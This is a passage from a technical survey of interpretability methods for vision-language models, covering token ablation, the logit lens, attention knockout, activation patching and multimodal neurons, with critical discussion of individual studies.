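Neo and colleagues tested whether groups of tokens are necessary by removing them from an intact photo, while Kumar S and colleagues tested whether a single token is close to sufficient by adding it to a ruined photo. Kumar S and colleagues also worked inside the encoder, where later layers can still spread a restored token's contents to other patches. With CLIP, they measured how well the image matched a caption, whereas Neo and colleagues measured whether a model gave the right answer.

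Tokens that summarise the whole image could produce both results. Restoring such a token in a ruined photo would supply much of what is missing, but removing it from an intact photo would have little effect because the object's own tokens still hold the evidence. A direct test would restore all of an object's tokens together, then an equal number from elsewhere, at the same point in the same model.

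Until someone runs that test, the ablations deserve more weight on questions about naming objects. They measure the model's answers, and the larger repeat covers thousands of objects, whereas the tracing study is small and its overlap measure is crude. An experimenter can reasonably start with the tokens on and around an object, but some influential tokens may lie elsewhere.

### Reading words off image tokens

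Token ablation shows that a model needs certain tokens without showing what they contain. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 for text-only models, tries to read the contents directly. It takes the vector $h_i^l$ at position $i$ after layer $l$, multiplies it by the model's output matrix $W_U$ as if this were the end of the network, and reports the highest-scoring word:

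$$\text{word}(i, l) = \arg\max_{w}\; (W_U h_i^l)_w$$

Neo and colleagues found that in LLaVA's later layers, many image tokens decode to words for what their patch shows. Tokens on a patterned sweater gave "swe", "diam" (probably for "diamond") and "cross". There was no strong reason to expect this, since LLaVA isn't trained to predict words at image positions.

The match rates were low, even at the layer that worked best for each photo. In 170 photos with large objects, an average of 23.7% of the object's patches decoded to the object's name in LLaVA-1.5, and 6.5% did in Qwen2-VL-2B. Choosing the best layer afterwards inflates these rates, but requiring the exact name lowers them, because "diam" on a sweater counts as a failure.

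A decoded word may also have nothing to do with the answer. In a photo of apples, some background tokens decoded to numbers, possibly a count of the apples. Neo and colleagues overwrote those tokens. The model's description stayed the same, and the numbers still appeared at the same positions, so the language model itself had probably produced them.

*LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak et al., 2026) argues that the low rates are mostly due to the lens. The output matrix suits vectors that are about to become the next word, unlike the vectors of image tokens in early layers. LatentLens instead compares an image token's vector with vectors that the same language model produces for ordinary sentences. The researchers ran about three million photo captions through the language model and stored word vectors from eight layers. To interpret an image token, they find the stored vectors closest to it in direction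 and report the words and sentences these came from. For example, a token on a church tower might match "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

GPT-5 then judged whether the five best matches had anything to do with the picture. On average across 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of image tokens were interpretable with LatentLens and 24% with the logit lens, by this measure. GPT-5's judgments agreed fairly well with human ratings (a kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

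The 68% is not comparable with Neo and colleagues' 23.7%. Krojer and colleagues counted a token as interpretable if just one of five words was relevant, and that word could describe the patch, its eight neighbours, a related idea or something elsewhere in the photo. The comparison with the logit lens is fairer because the same judge scored both methods. The advantage also varies between models. With LatentLens, 55% to 62% of tokens were interpretable in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but only 33% to 35% were in the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

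LatentLens also helps explain why image tokens look meaningless when they first enter the language model. At that point they already resemble text vectors from the middle of the network, often layers 8 to 16, and are closer to words in context than to bare vocabulary entries.

The two lenses can disagree about the same token. On a picture of written text, LatentLens matched a token to the word it showed, "couch", while the logit lens gave "potato", a plausible next word. Someone using the logit lens to check what the model had seen would have drawn the wrong conclusion. But LatentLens is an observational method, and Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the words it finds affect the model's answers.

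### Blocking a route

Since only attention moves information between positions, an experimenter can find the route from image to answer by closing parts of it. Attention knockout, which Mor Geva and colleagues introduced in 2023 for text-only models, does this by adding a second mask to the causal one. Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, write it as

$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + M + M^{\text{ko}}\right), \qquad M^{\text{ko}}_{p,q} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } q \in \text{source and } p \in \text{reader} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

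where $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys, $d$ is their length, and $M$ is the causal mask. As with the causal mask, minus infinity stops position $p$ from receiving anything from position $q$ in that layer.

In the bedroom example, the experimenter could block the tokens of "What is on the bed?" from attending to the image tokens, while the last position could still attend to them directly. If the probability of "cat" fell, that would mean at least some of the image evidence normally passes through the question's tokens.

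Blocking attention between two positions in a single layer usually does little, because the same information can pass between them one layer later. Experimenters therefore block several consecutive layers together and slide this window through the network. If the answer's probability falls, that suggests something important moved between those positions in those layers, although some of the fall may come from the attention that the block diverts to other tokens.

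### Through the question, in two stages

Zhang and colleagues studied cross-modal information flow using six types of question from the GQA dataset, with about 920 examples of each. They kept questions that the model answered correctly and blocked nine layers at a time. They reported the relative change in the answer's probability, $100 \times (p_2 - p_1)/p_1$, where $p_1$ is the probability before the block and $p_2$ is the probability after it. Their main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers.

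| Reader | Source | Layers with the largest effect | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Image | 0 to 4 | About −60% on average |
| Question | Image | Around 10 | About −21% on average for four question types, less for the other two |
| Last position | Question | Middle | Up to about −30% for one question type |
| Last position | Image | None | Negligible, with a slight fall for one question type |

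According to these results, information moves from the image to the question's tokens twice, and then from those tokens to the last position. Very little moves directly from the image to the last position. The logit lens results are consistent with this order. At the last position, the correct answer's probability rises from near zero in the middle layers, soon after the transfer from the image to the question's tokens ends.

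To see what the model takes from the image in each reading, the researchers blocked the patches showing objects relevant to the question separately from the other patches. Blocking the other patches caused most of the early fall, and blocking the relevant patches caused most of the later one. Zhang and colleagues infer that the model first gives the question's tokens a general impression of the scene and then adds details of the objects the question mentions.

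The evidence for the later stage is more convincing than the evidence for the early one. The "other" patches usually make up most of the image, so blocking them in the first few layers redirects a lot of attention, which could by itself harm the answer. The early stage also relied less on these patches in the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B.

### Does the answer position read the image directly?

Neo and colleagues also used attention knockout but concluded instead that the last position reads the object directly in the middle to late layers. They blocked the last position of LLaVA-1.5 from reading the object's tokens and the ones next to them, on open questions such as "What is on the bed?". The model kept 82% of its performance when the block covered layers 15 to 24, and 67% when it covered every layer.

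The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If 67% of performance remains when the direct route is blocked everywhere, much of the evidence must reach the last position indirectly. Neo and colleagues didn't block the question's tokens from attending to the image, so the route Zhang and colleagues describe was still available in their experiment. Neo and colleagues also began each reply with "It is a". Blocking only "a" would still let "It" and "is" attend to the image and pass information from it to "a".

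A difference remains, since Zhang and colleagues found almost no direct reading. Their measure can't explain this, because it is more sensitive than a count of correct answers and should have made direct reading easier to detect. If the probability of "cat" fell from 0.90 to 0.60, they would record a 33% fall, while a count of correct answers would record no change. The layer windows don't explain it either, because windows of nine and ten layers are nearly the same size.

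The task is a better explanation. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types offer the possible answers, as in "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?". The tokens for "wood" and "metal" can collect the visual evidence, and the last position then only has to choose between them. In "What is on the bed?", the text doesn't contain the answer. The one question type for which Zhang and colleagues saw some direct reading, "In which part of the image is the dog?", doesn't list the options either. (The fit isn't perfect, because "What is common to the bike and the dog?" offers no options and showed no such effect.)

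Kim and colleagues found that image information goes straight to the last few tokens, also by asking models to name the main object in a photo. In their account, the meaning of the question first moves to the tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, and those tokens then take in the relevant information from the image. Zhang and colleagues describe the opposite order, in which image information first moves to the question tokens.

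Longer replies seem to use both routes. Kaduri and colleagues asked InternVL2-76B to "describe the image" for 80 photos, blocked different routes in every layer, and had another language model compare the objects mentioned before and after blocking. They measured agreement with an F1 score, which is 1 when the two lists match and 0 when they share nothing. Because matching objects is ambiguous, the score was only about 0.8 even when a block had almost no effect.

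When the reply tokens couldn't attend to the image tokens, the score was 0.4. A description of a black cat in a bathroom sink still mentioned the cat and the sink, but left out the tap and the toothpaste. The tokens of "describe the image" had evidently passed on the gist of the photo, although the instruction was the same for every photo. The details seem to come directly from the image tokens. In the middle layers, attention from an object's name peaked on or right next to that object in up to 73% of cases.

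When the instruction's tokens couldn't attend to the image, the score fell to zero, even though the reply's tokens still could. Kaduri and colleagues take this to confirm that the instruction holds a compressed version of the image. But the model's replies were apologies that it couldn't see or describe images, rather than vague or mistaken descriptions. The instruction's tokens may therefore carry the simple fact that there is a photo to describe, and without it the model may refuse before using any details of the image.

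Another of their results weakens the case for an early stage. When they allowed all text to read the image only in layers 20 to 40, the score was between 0.75 and 0.81, close to normal. InternVL2-76B can therefore describe a photo without reading it in the first 20 layers, whereas LLaVA-1.5-13B lost most of its confidence when Zhang and colleagues blocked image reading in its first few layers. The two studies differ in model and task, so it's unclear which difference explains the contrast.

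### A single token as the gate

All of these models began as language models and were later trained to use images. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compares such models with Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained from scratch on mixed image and text tokens. In both groups, a special token marks the end of the image. It corresponds to no patch, but it comes after all the image tokens and can attend to them all.

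The researchers blocked the text's access to either this marker or the image tokens. The table gives the scores for answering questions (VQAv2) and writing captions (MS-COCO).

| Model and task | Intact | End-of-image token blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, questions | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Chameleon-7B, captions | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3, questions | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
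| Emu3, captions | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, questions | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, captions | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

One marker token affects Chameleon's output more than all the image tokens together, but has no effect on LLaVA-OneVision's. Emu3's captions depend mostly on the marker, while its answers to questions depend slightly more on the image tokens.

Serra and colleagues suggest that the gate forms when a model trains from scratch, learns to produce images as well as text, and uses image tokens that record local appearance more than meaning. Janus and VILA-U can also produce images, but they started from language models and have no such gate. With only two models trained from scratch, the researchers can't separate these causes. Further training can also replace the gate. When the researchers continued the kind of training used for Emu3 or Chameleon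 with the marker hidden from the text, the model learned to pass visual information through other tokens.

A heat map over the image patches would be misleading for Chameleon. By the time image information passes to the text tokens, most of what is useful is in a marker token that doesn't correspond to any part of the picture. An experimenter would have to trace the marker token's contents back to the patches they came from, or else hide the pixels.

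### Newer models

In later knockout experiments on newer models, the important layers differ between models and can vary with the task, so a layer range from one model is a poor guide to another. Schaumlöffel and colleagues blocked attention from all later tokens to an object's tokens, four layers at a time. This did the most damage in the early to middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 and in the middle to later layers of InternVL3.5-8B. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Liu and colleagues found that drawing a box depended most on layers 16 to 23, while spatial answers also depended on several groups of earlier layers.

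The importance of answer options has held up better. *From Vision to Language* (Testa, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B on short videos, each with two descriptions in Italian, one correct and one subtly wrong. In one pair, a girl walks on a carpet in one description and on a path in the other. The researchers blocked attention from different parts of the text to the video in all layers and compared the log-probabilities of the two descriptions. Visual information entered mainly at the tokens of the two options, especially the nouns. Verbs mattered more when the question was about the order of events.

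This supports the task-based explanation of the disagreement between Neo and Zhang, in two model families and with video. The results on the order of events are less reliable. On those items, the models gave the correct sentence the higher probability only 43% to 44% of the time, which is below chance. When asked to answer "A" or "B", they were right 73% to 77% of the time. Testa and colleagues suspect that words such as "before" and "right after" bias the sentence probabilities regardless of what the video shows.

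### The same fact gets credited to different tokens

An attribution score depends on the layer where it is measured, because the evidence moves. Suppose a model with 32 layers gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 in the bedroom example. The experimenter overwrites one group of vectors at one layer and records how far the probability falls. The numbers are invented, but they follow the route Zhang and colleagues describe.

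| Vectors overwritten | Before layer 1 | After layer 15 | After layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens on and around the cat | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Question tokens | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Last position | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.88 |

The model uses the photo to the same extent in every column. A score taken before layer 1 correctly credits the cat's image tokens. A score taken after layer 15 makes the question look more than seven times as important as the cat, although the question's tokens now contain information from the cat's tokens. After layer 30, nearly all the information is at the last position, so the score doesn't show how much either input contributed.

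In a conversation, an attribution method can credit an earlier question with evidence that came from the image. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) reports that when a model receives several questions about one photo, the tokens of the earlier questions pass visual context to the later ones. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the later questions' attention to the relevant region, relative to a random region, was 7% higher than when the model received each question alone. Blocking the earlier questions' tokens from attending to the image removed this gain. These attention measurements don't show how much the answers depended on the extra context, but an attribution method that removes the first question might also remove some visual evidence.

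The safest place to measure the photo's total contribution is where the image tokens enter the language model, before any text token has attended to them. Overwriting them there affects the photo's direct route to the answer as well as its routes through the question and any end-of-image marker. If the word "bed" in the question gets a high score in a middle layer, an experimenter can test whether that position carries information from the photo. They run the same question with two different photos and copy the vector at "bed" from one run into the other. The word is the same in both runs, so any change in the answer must come from information about the photo at that position.

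## What does swapping activations between two images show?

Copying the vector at "bed" from one run of the model into another is an example of activation patching. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used this method, which they called causal tracing, to find where text-only models store facts. Unlike token ablation, which removes the information a token held, patching replaces it with what the same position held for a different input. If two photos differ in only one fact, the experimenter knows which fact the patch changed.

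### Three runs

Suppose two photos are identical except that a banana is yellow in one and blue in the other, and the question is "What colour is this banana?". The experimenter tracks how far "yellow" leads "blue" in the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities:

$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{yellow}) - \text{logit}(\text{blue})$$

In the clean run, the model receives the yellow banana and the experimenter saves its activations. In the corrupted run, it receives the blue banana. In the patched run, it receives the blue banana again, but the experimenter overwrites one chosen activation with the saved one and lets the later layers continue from there. Two differences summarise the outcome:

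$$\text{TE} = \Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}} \qquad \text{IE}(c) = \Delta_{\text{patched}(c)} - \Delta_{\text{corrupt}}$$

The total effect (TE) is how much changing the photo changes the model's output. The indirect effect (IE) is how much of that change is reversed when component $c$ alone is set to the value it had for the yellow banana. Dividing IE by TE gives a restoration score, which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean result.

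If the lead is 6 for the yellow banana and −4 for the blue one, the total effect is 10. The table gives invented results for a model with 32 layers.

| Activation copied from the yellow-banana run | Lead of "yellow" | Indirect effect | Restoration score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All image tokens, after layer 12 | 5 | 9 | 0.90 | yellow |
| Question tokens, after layer 12 | −3.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 | blue |
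| Last position, after layer 12 | −4 | 0 | 0 | blue |
| One attention head, in layer 20 | −1 | 3 | 0.30 | blue |
| Last position, after layer 28 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 0.95 | yellow |

The scores add up to more than 1 because the image tokens and the last position in late layers are stages of the same route. The attention head restores almost a third of the effect without changing the answer, so a study that counted only changed answers would miss it.

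A high score means the activation was sufficient to restore the clean answer. To test whether a component is necessary, the experimenter has to remove it from an ordinary run or patch in the opposite direction.

### Choosing the corrupted input

The meaning of a high score depends on how the two inputs differ. The simplest way to corrupt an image is to add noise. In a study of hallucinated objects in five VLMs, Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every image token, with three times the standard deviation of the tokens. Accuracy on yes/no questions fell to about 50%, which is chance. Noise this strong destroys everything in the picture at once, so a high score shows that a component passes on some information about the image but doesn't show which information. Noisy tokens are also unlike anything in the model's training.

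*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the image with a real photo that differs in one respect. One pair shows a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass. The question names both possible answers, as in "Is this person feeling happy or angry?" for a pair of faces. A high score then means a component carries information that distinguishes those two answers.

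The choice of corruption changed the findings. In BLIP, an older VLM, only the last feed-forward layers scored high with noise, while the middle layers scored high with matched photos. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that noise is unreliable, partly because studies of text-only models also found that middle layers matter. This is weak evidence against noise, since the two kinds of corruption test different things and both results could be correct. Their more persuasive evidence is that photos edited with an image generator produced nearly the same pattern as the matched photos.

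The puppy and the goat are still in separate photos, with different poses and backgrounds, and patching activations may restore any of these differences. *V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) avoids this by editing a single photo. GPT-4o suggests a change to the question, such as replacing "red" with "green", then one program outlines the relevant region and another repaints it. The researchers inspected the results and discarded about 10% because the edit had failed or had altered something else. Each edit changes an object, an attribute or a relation between objects, so a high score concerns that one property. Editing also keeps the scene in place, so an image token and its replacement show the same part of it, whereas a puppy and a goat in separate photos may occupy different image patches.

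Wang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B matched image and text at about layers 5 to 10 for objects and layers 9 to 15 for attributes and relations. They used only yes/no questions, and kept only those for which the edit changed a correct answer, since otherwise there would be nothing to restore. Like Neo and colleagues' filter, this excludes every case in which the model ignored the image.

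### Blue bananas and yellow answers

When a VLM receives a photo of a blue banana and answers "yellow", it may have failed to detect the blue, or it may have detected it but followed the language prior instead. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in ten VLMs with up to 72 billion parameters, using a dataset of everyday objects in their usual and altered colours.

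The researchers first applied the logit lens to the last position to find the layer where the visible colour overtakes the usual one. On average, this happened between 36% and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model. For nine of the models, they then copied activations near that layer from the run with the ordinary photo into the run with the altered one. They used 100 pairs of photos per model and counted how often the answer flipped from the altered colour to the usual one.

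| Positions copied | Answers flipped, range over nine models |
|---|---|
| Last position only | 0% to 1% |
| All text positions | 0% to 2% |
| All image positions | 51% to 84% |
| Whole sequence | 60% to 84% |

The whole-sequence patch had to produce the same first word as the yellow-banana run, because replacing every vector at a layer gives the later layers exactly the input they received in that run. This would be true at any layer, so the result confirms that the patch was applied properly but does not show that the layer the researchers chose is special. The answers that didn't flip were ones where the model had already given the usual colour, or where the patch led to a third answer.

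Copying the image and text tokens separately is more informative. In seven of the nine models, copying the image tokens alone had 97% to 101% of the effect of copying everything, so the image tokens still held the colour at the patched layer, and later layers still read it from them. Copying the text tokens alone had almost no effect, but the text positions could still have held colour information, because later layers could read blue from the unchanged image tokens. In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying the image tokens flipped 57 answers, copying the text flipped none, and copying both flipped 82. In the 25 cases that flipped only when both were copied, blue information already at the text positions was enough to preserve the original answer when only the image tokens were replaced.

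Patching the last position had no effect because the patch came too early. In the three models for which the paper names the patched layer, it was about two layers before the average crossover (for example, layer 12 compared with 13.5 in LLaVA-1.5-7B). Most of the colour information had not yet reached the last position, so later layers could still retrieve "blue" from the image tokens.

The patching experiment doesn't test the title's claim, which is about wrong answers, because an answer can flip from "blue" to "yellow" only if the model's original answer was "blue", which was correct. The evidence about wrong answers is observational. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues measured the distance between the model's internal vectors for the altered and ordinary photos. The average distance for correct answers was 0.81 to 1.20 times the distance for wrong ones, so the models seem to have encoded the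 altered colour about equally well in both cases. Simple classifiers trained to read the colour from the activations were also about equally confident in both.

The paper also reports that the visible colour's lead at the final layer predicts which models succeed, with a correlation of 0.847 across seven models. This adds little, because that lead determines the answer. In a more useful test, the researchers took the average difference between activations for altered and ordinary photos and added it to the model's activations while it answered. This raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points in three models, though most of the errors remained in all three. In InternVL2-8B, the gain was 3.4 points at layer 3 but only 0.3 at layer 26, so the layer where a decision becomes visible may be a poor place to change it. There is good evidence that the models detect the blue, but the cause of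 the wrong answers is less certain.

### Changing the question instead of the photo

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, patched only the last position and found large effects. They used the same dataset but kept the photo fixed and changed the question. For a blue strawberry, the answer to "What color is this strawberry here?" is blue, while the answer to "What color is a strawberry usually?" is red.

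Five VLMs with 3 to 10 billion parameters answered the second question correctly for 92% to 96% of ordinary photos, but for only 18% to 56% of photos altered to show the wrong colour. For each model, the researchers analysed only the altered photos for which it answered both questions correctly, which left 73 to 212 of 467.

Lietzow and colleagues copied the last position's vector from one question's run to the other's, one layer at a time, and found that the effect built up mostly in the second half of the network. They then patched individual attention heads and selected those with unusually high restoration scores, which came to between 8 and 24 heads in each model (1.6% to 3.8% of the total). Setting these heads' output at the last position to zero flipped 68% to 96% of answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers about the visible colour. They conclude that these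 models answer from the image by default and need a small set of heads to override the image with stored knowledge.

The pattern also appeared outside colour questions. The researchers repeated the procedure on odd scenes such as a snowplough clearing sand, with 17 to 33 examples per model. Switching off the selected heads flipped 38% to 59% of answers about what is usual and 4% to 14% of answers about what the picture showed.

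### Why the last position matters in one study and not the other

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues traced which colour the banana is, while Lietzow and colleagues traced which colour the question asks for. When the photo changes, the difference between the runs begins in the image tokens and reaches the last position later. When only the question changes, any image tokens that come before it are identical in both runs, so swapping them would have no effect.

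The depth of the patch also matters. As a check, Lietzow and colleagues kept the question fixed and changed the photo, and patching the last position still worked in the second half of the network. Golovanevsky and colleagues also changed the photo, and in LLaVA-1.5-7B they got the largest effects by patching the label at the end of the prompt that opens the model's turn. All the important heads they list are in layer 14 or later. These two studies suggest that last-position patching fails only in layers before the relevant information reaches that position. This may explain why Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, who patched LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 12, present the method as failing in VLMs.

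### Cross-attention heads and self-attention heads

Golovanevsky and colleagues searched BLIP's cross-attention layers and LLaVA-1.5's self-attention layers for heads whose patching effect was at least two standard deviations above average on each of their three datasets. They then examined those heads' attention maps.

BLIP had three such heads. The head in layer 3 attended from a word to the matching part of the picture, such as from "anger" to the mouth. The head in layer 5 usually attended away from the named object. The head in layer 0 moved attention away from a few outlier patches that otherwise receive most of it. In LLaVA, the heads that mattered for changes to both image and text also mainly moved attention away from outlier patches, and did not link words to objects. The researchers conclude that cross-attention heads, unlike self-attention heads, connect words to image regions.

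The patching scores are causal evidence that these heads matter, but the descriptions of what they do come from attention maps. The researchers also took the maps from different positions, the answer word in BLIP and the end of the prompt in LLaVA. Gandikota and Bau's gaze heads in Qwen3-VL-8B are self-attention heads, and they do follow the object the model is describing. The contrast between BLIP and LLaVA may therefore be specific to those two models rather than due to their designs.

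### Units that push towards a hallucinated object

Liu and colleagues used patching to compare correct answers with hallucinated ones. They asked about objects that were absent from the photo, so the correct answer was always "no". In every model, one group of attention and feed-forward units had larger indirect effects when the model answered correctly. These units were mostly in the middle and later layers. A second group had larger effects when the model hallucinated. Those units were concentrated in early layers and at the two ends of the network.

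When the model had answered correctly, restoring a unit from the first group raised the lead of "no" by 0.13 to 1.59 on average. When it had hallucinated, restoring the same units lowered that lead by 0.07 to 1.08. Liu and colleagues infer that in these cases the units that normally carry visual evidence carry the model's mistaken expectation instead. A simpler possibility is that the units merely pass on the model's decision. A patch tends to pull the corrupted run towards the clean run, and here the clean run had produced "yes", so the effect of restoring such units would also change sign.

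Their other test is more convincing because it uses intact photos. Scaling down the output of the second group reduced hallucinations by 40% to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. In LLaVA-1.6, where the researchers scaled down only the ten strongest units, the hallucination rate fell from 5% to 3%. Scaling down the same number of random units did not reduce hallucinations in any of the three models where they tried it. Switching off the first group reduced accuracy to chance.

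The same settings also reduced errors about relations between objects in three of the five models, but reduced errors about attributes in only two. Attribute errors, such as the wrong colour, may therefore have different causes from invented objects.

### Readable information that the model does not use

Patching tests whether activations affect the answer, while a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, tests what information can be read from them. A probe can read information from activations that don't affect the answer, or fail to read it from activations that do.

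Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photos. When a model answered wrongly, they checked whether the right answer was readable from the object's image tokens. Their probe applies the logit lens to each token $k$ at each layer $l$ and calculates what share of the rival words rank below the right one:

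$$s_l(k) = \frac{1}{|T^-|}\sum_{u \in T^-} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{rank}_l(k,u) > \text{rank}_l(k,\text{right word})\big]$$

where $T^-$ is the set of rival words and rank 1 is the best. If "red" outranks nine of ten other colours, the score is 0.9. A classifier combines the scores from all the layers, and a second probe checks whether the model has located the object.

By this measure, the necessary evidence was present in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Because the probe can be wrong, the researchers also calculated a lower bound. Let $M = 1$ if the probe finds the evidence and $M = 0$ if it does not, and let $M_{\text{noise}}$ be its result after they add noise to the object. Among the errors, the share with the evidence present is at least

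$$1 - \frac{P(M = 0)}{P(M_{\text{noise}} = 0)}$$

The bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. LLaVA's figures imply that the probe failed on about 69% of the errors once the object was noisy, since 1 − 0.156/0.69 is about 0.77. The bound relies on the probe failing at least that often when the evidence is truly missing. It would be too high if the probe could often guess the answer from the type of object, for example by answering "wooden" for every table.

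Veikherman and colleagues then increased the text tokens' attention to the object in every layer. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the evidence and 12% of the other errors. The difference supports their diagnosis, although about three quarters of the errors with readable evidence remained. The change also made 4.7% of correct answers wrong. These results cover only colour, material and shape, which the model can usually judge from the object alone.

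Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions in a much simpler system, an image transformer with no language model, trained to count black squares and rectangles. In their main example, they ran the model on an image with two shapes and on the same image with one shape removed. They then copied the token of the remaining shape from the two-shape run into the one-shape run.

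In the middle layers, copying the shape's token changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the patched image still had one shape in the same place. A probe could barely read the count from such tokens in those layers. In the final layers, a probe could read it more than 90% of the time, but copying the token no longer changed the answer. This is probably because the network takes its answer from a separate summary token, and by then it was too late for the shape's token to contribute. Probes could read the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

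Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images, and the transferred counts were often only partly right. In one case, the original image had three shapes, and copying a token from it raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. A simple probe can also miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, so information that is barely readable may still be present. The results for the final layers are safer to generalise. Finding the right answer in a VLM's image tokens near the end of the network doesn't show that any later step uses it.

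### When a patch misleads

A patched run can put the model in a state that no real input would produce. Patching only the image tokens combines tokens from a photo of a yellow banana with question tokens that may already contain information from a photo of a blue one. Later layers may respond to this mixture differently than to either photo. Setting a head's output to zero is also artificial, since the head may never output zero in an ordinary run.

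Backup components can hide a component's effect. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Lietzow and colleagues found 21 heads that supported answers about the usual colour. They switched off the whole group, and 85.5% of the answers that flipped did not change when any one head was switched off alone. The most influential single head flipped only 9.4% of answers, so a search that tested one head at a time might have dismissed them all. In PaliGemma 3B, by contrast, one head in layer 15 flipped 58.7%.

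The components a search finds also depend on the pair of inputs. Lietzow and colleagues selected heads twice, once by changing the question and once by changing the photo, and then switched off each set. The table shows the percentage of answers that flipped.

| Model | Heads found by changing the question: usual colour / visible colour | Heads found by changing the photo: usual colour / visible colour |
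|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9 / 1.4 | 1.4 / 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4 / 2.4 | 0.5 / 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0 / 7.5 | 3.8 / 32.1 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9 / 0.8 | 35.7 / 17.4 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7 / 1.7 | 25.7 / 1.8 |

In three of the models, the second set of heads mattered more for the visible colour than for the usual one, which reverses the original pattern. Part of the asymmetry in the main result therefore comes from selecting heads by changing the question. Lietzow and colleagues point out that no set flipped more than 40.6% of answers about the visible colour, so those answers still seem harder to disrupt. They propose an experiment that combines both photos with both questions. If a head resolves conflicts between image and memory, its response to the conflicting combination should exceed the sum of its responses to the two changes made separately.

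## Do single neurons connect what is seen to what is said?

The attention heads and feed-forward units in the patching experiments are large components. A feed-forward unit contains thousands of neurons, each holding one number at each position in the sequence. If one neuron became active on the patches that show a horse and also pushed the model towards the word "horse", it would connect a place in the photo to a word in the answer. Researchers call such a neuron multimodal. They also use the term for any neuron that responds to the same concept in pictures and in words, which is a weaker condition.

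### Spider-Man in photos, drawings and print

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) reports neurons of the weaker kind in CLIP. The researchers studied early versions whose image encoders were mainly convolutional networks, whereas LLaVA uses a transformer version. One neuron responded to photos of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him, and pictures of the printed word "spider". Of 50 neurons sampled from one late layer, the researchers could interpret 76%. Another 18% had several unrelated meanings, and 6% had no meaning they could identify.

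Printed words could override the rest of the picture. When Goh and colleagues wrote "iPod" eight times across a photo of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI, which developed CLIP, also describes a neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Activating it could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

If that neuron is active, the picture may contain a piggy bank, dollar signs or both. The activation alone can't show which, so an experimenter would have to cover each in turn to find out. CLIP receives both as pixels, since "text" in this study means writing inside the picture. A neuron that responds to both therefore doesn't show whether a VLM's answer came from the image or from the user's typed question.

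Many concepts have no neuron of their own. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP often correctly identified photos as taken in San Francisco, but they could not find a San Francisco neuron. They suspect the information is spread over many neurons.

### Horses in a text-only model

Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, looked for neurons that turn visual input into words. They used an existing model that joins GPT-J, a language model, to BEIT, an image encoder trained without any text. A single linear layer, trained on captioned images, converts BEIT's 196 patch vectors into GPT-J's input format. GPT-J itself was trained only on text, so any of its neurons that responded to horses in photos must have developed from that training.

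GPT-J has 28 layers with 16,384 neurons each. A neuron's activation $A_k$ scales a fixed output vector $w_k$, and the feed-forward unit adds up these scaled vectors (apart from a constant):

$$f = \sum_k A_k\, w_k$$

To score a neuron, the researchers let the model write a caption and take its first noun, such as "horse". Let $y$ be that word's logit. Treating $y$ as a straight line in $A_k$ gives an estimate of how much the logit would fall if the neuron were switched off:

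$$y(A_k) - y(0) \;\approx\; A_k\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k}$$

If the horse neuron has an activation of 4 at one patch and the gradient there is 0.002, its score is 0.008. One backward pass gives the gradients for every neuron at every patch.

The paper's own formula differs slightly. It uses $Z_k$, the neuron's value before the activation function (GELU) converts it into $A_k$:

$$g_k = Z_k\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial Z_k}$$

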